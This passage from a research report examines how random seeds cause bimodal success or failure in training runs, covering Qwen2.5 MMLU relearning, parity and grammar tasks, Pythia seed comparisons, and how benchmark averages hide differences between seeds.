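Training hundreds of full-sized language models would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They took the finished model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and then trained the whole network further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 sets of random weights for each of these settings:

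| Model | MMLU share of the data | Accuracy across 80 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Most runs near 0 |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One cluster near 0, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion | Over 20% | All runs around 25% or above |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All runs around 25% or above |

Runs succeeded more often with more MMLU data and with a larger model. Runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model also split into two clusters, but at lower MMLU shares, and each of those mixtures had only 20 runs.

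The two clusters at 10 percent remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. A dip test, which measures how far results depart from the closest distribution with a single peak, rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). At 5 percent, loss also revealed clusters among the failed runs, which accuracy had hidden because nearly all of those runs scored about zero. But the loss on the training data formed a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds. Runs with similar overall loss can therefore differ sharply in one skill, and a comparison using one run at each loss would miss this.

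The comparison between the two sizes is less clean than it looks. The larger model made five passes through its data and the smaller one only two, so on the same mixture it saw each question two and a half times as often. Better evidence that size itself matters comes from the addition experiment, where every size had the same training schedule, and from Pythia, where Baherwani and colleagues found that only smaller models failed to learn string repetition. (At the larger sizes, ten successes out of ten still leave room for a failure rate of up to about 26 percent.)

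Unlike Gu and colleagues' biography experiments, this experiment can't distinguish an exposure threshold from capacity allocation, because raising the MMLU share also increased the number of exposures.

### How much of this is about answer format?

A model that picks one of four options at random scores 25 percent on MMLU. A score near zero means the model was not giving valid answers. The clusters therefore differ largely in whether a run had learned to answer in the required format, though runs that scored well above 25 percent had also recovered some of the original model's knowledge. None of the settings fully restored Qwen2.5's original score.

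This jump differs from the one Du and colleagues found in their exam results, where models rose above 25 percent. The split in the Qwen2.5 runs is evidence that learning a format can depend on luck, but it is weaker evidence about whether learning knowledge or reasoning does.

Reinitializing the top of a model is also a limited substitute for pretraining it again. All 80 runs started with the same lower layers, including whatever those layers had learned about the exam subjects. The experiment therefore tested whether a model with a new final layer can relearn to use what its lower layers had already learned, given fairly little training. Seeds might matter more in full pretraining because every layer starts out random, or less because training lasts much longer.

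### Gradual and sudden effects of data

Ma (2026), in *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, measured how the chance of success changes with the amount of data. Small transformers read 11 bits and had to output the parity of the bits so far at every position. A run counted as successful if it got every position right on at least 80 percent of unseen inputs at some point within 120 passes through its training set. The share of successful runs closely followed

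P(N) = 1 / (1 + (1,111/N)^3.8)

where N is the number of training examples. This gives 18 percent at 750 examples, 50 percent at 1,111 and 76 percent at 1,500. Individual runs could still improve abruptly, so here too a gradual change in probability lay behind sudden changes in single models.

The curve isolates the effect of data less well than the addition experiment isolates the effect of size. Each run drew its own training set, so chance differences in the examples added to those in the starting weights. And because the number of passes was fixed, a run with twice the data also got about twice as many updates. A convolutional network, which combines neighboring positions with a fixed learned filter, needed only 349 examples for an even chance of success, and its success rate rose more steeply. Some of the transformers later lost the skill as training continued, and many of these regained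 it, so a run that had succeeded might still fail if tested at a different point in training.

The chance of success does not always change gradually. Zhao and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. To turn "The dog who can't swim can run" into a question, a model has to move the main verb's "can" to the front. A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead produces "Can't the dog who swim can run?" All the questions in the training data fit both rules. Other sentences, which the model only had to copy, contained hints about sentence structure.

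When sentences with a clause in the middle made up 10 percent of the copied ones, average accuracy on new questions jumped from near zero to about 80 percent. Runs with different seeds either learned the wrong rule and scored near zero, or scored 80 to 100 percent. The jump in the average therefore means that the probability of success itself changed suddenly, at least between the mixtures tested. Even when all the copied sentences had a clause in the middle, some runs still learned the wrong rule.

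Model size had a different effect here than it did on addition. With 90 percent of these sentences, three-layer models clustered around 70 percent accuracy, so they applied neither rule consistently. Six-layer models were more likely to follow one rule strictly. Most followed the correct rule and scored 100 percent, but some followed the wrong one and scored zero. Zhao and colleagues attribute the three-layer result to a lack of capacity, but a few of those runs apparently reached 100 percent. If so, three layers are enough to represent the correct rule.

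### Why do some runs fail?

The failed runs on the grammar task had learned a rule that worked on all the training questions, so they were not stuck on a plateau, and more training of the same kind might never have changed the rule. The same is probably true of the addition and counting runs, which had also mastered their training problems. A simple shortage of capacity or exposure doesn't explain these failures, since other runs succeeded with the same model size and type of data. This report counts them as effects of training dynamics, though the runs differ in which solution gradient descent finds, and not only in how soon it finds one.

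Other runs fail only because training stops too early. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) studies a recurrent network that stays at chance for hundreds or thousands of steps and then improves sharply. When training stopped at step 2,000, 8 of 16 seeds had solved the task and another five were partway through the improvement. With a schedule of 4,000 steps, only three seeds failed to solve it. A fixed stopping point can therefore divide runs into two clusters even if all of them would eventually succeed. This could explain part of the split in Qwen2.5, where the smaller model trained for only two passes.

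The point in training at which a model learns a task can vary a lot between seeds. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) used three seeds at each of six model sizes. Models trained from different seeds typically learned hard tasks 300 to 3,600 steps apart, although they always learned easy tasks first. Accuracy can also rise and fall within a run, as *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports for addition problems longer than those in the main task's training data. Some of its five seeds succeeded and others failed purely because of their starting weights, but a run's final score also depended on when training ended.

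Sometimes a training run produces a model that is worse overall. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight language models trained with an ordinary recipe, differing only in starting weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Those three were worse at predicting text, so they would probably have counted as failures on a test of any particular skill. Researchers can catch this problem by checking the overall loss, as Zhao and colleagues did for Qwen2.5.

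### Benchmarks can hide differences between seeds

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 of the fifty Pythia runs for *PolyPythias* and added the five that already existed. They found pretraining to be largely stable. At each size, average benchmark accuracy was similar across seeds, except for two outliers at 410 million parameters that both had sudden spikes in training loss. Every model stayed at chance on several harder benchmarks, so those couldn't reveal any difference between seeds.

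This seems to conflict with what Baherwani and colleagues found in the same runs, but they tested single prompts, whereas a benchmark averages over many questions. Two models can have the same score and get different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and by the end of training it was about 0.5. If answers are spread evenly over four options, models trained from two different seeds give the same answer about 63 percent of the time at that level of agreement.

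The same averaging may explain why seeds made so little difference in Gu and colleagues' biography experiments. A score averaged over hundreds of thousands of people can stay almost constant even if each run learns about different people.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared next-token predictions across five of the Pythia seeds at each model size. Early in training, the predictions became more alike while the models were learning how common each token is, then diverged as the models started to use context. After about step 2,000, the larger models slowly converged again. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. Predictions of rare tokens differed most and ended training further apart than they began.

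This pattern fits the idea that small models can't learn everything and the seed influences what they miss. It would also arise if all the models were converging on the same predictions, but the small ones more slowly. Fehlauer and colleagues lean toward the first explanation and suggest that stable predictions may require a certain model size.

### Repeated runs of larger models

Models with more than 1 billion parameters are rarely pretrained repeatedly, and the results mostly concern benchmark averages. In a later paper from Allen-Zhu and Li's series on the physics of language models, changing the seed of a 1.3-billion-parameter model moved scores by up to 4 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, and by up to 9 points on a test of extracting information from documents. The variation was similar when only the starting weights changed and the data order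 stayed the same. Every model scored close to chance on questions that required combining two facts from the prompt, so the experiment could not show whether some seeds learn this skill before others.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs also tended to fluctuate between the last few checkpoints of a single run. Developers can therefore estimate ordinary noise from one run's late checkpoints, without training extra models. But this method can't reveal a second cluster of runs, because a run that has settled on a failed solution may score steadily at every late checkpoint.

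*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) repeated one 3-billion-parameter setup three times and got average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. It ran each of its other configurations once, since the 3-billion-parameter experiments alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens. Three similar results do not rule out bimodal outcomes, even for a single skill, because if one run in five failed, three runs would still all succeed about half the time.

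Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) list sets of repeated training runs. The largest models in these sets are ten Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, whose checkpoints were not public at the time. The GPT-3 and LaMDA curves that made emergence a subject of debate have only one model at each size, so nobody knows how far the jumps would have moved if the developers had trained those models again from different seeds.
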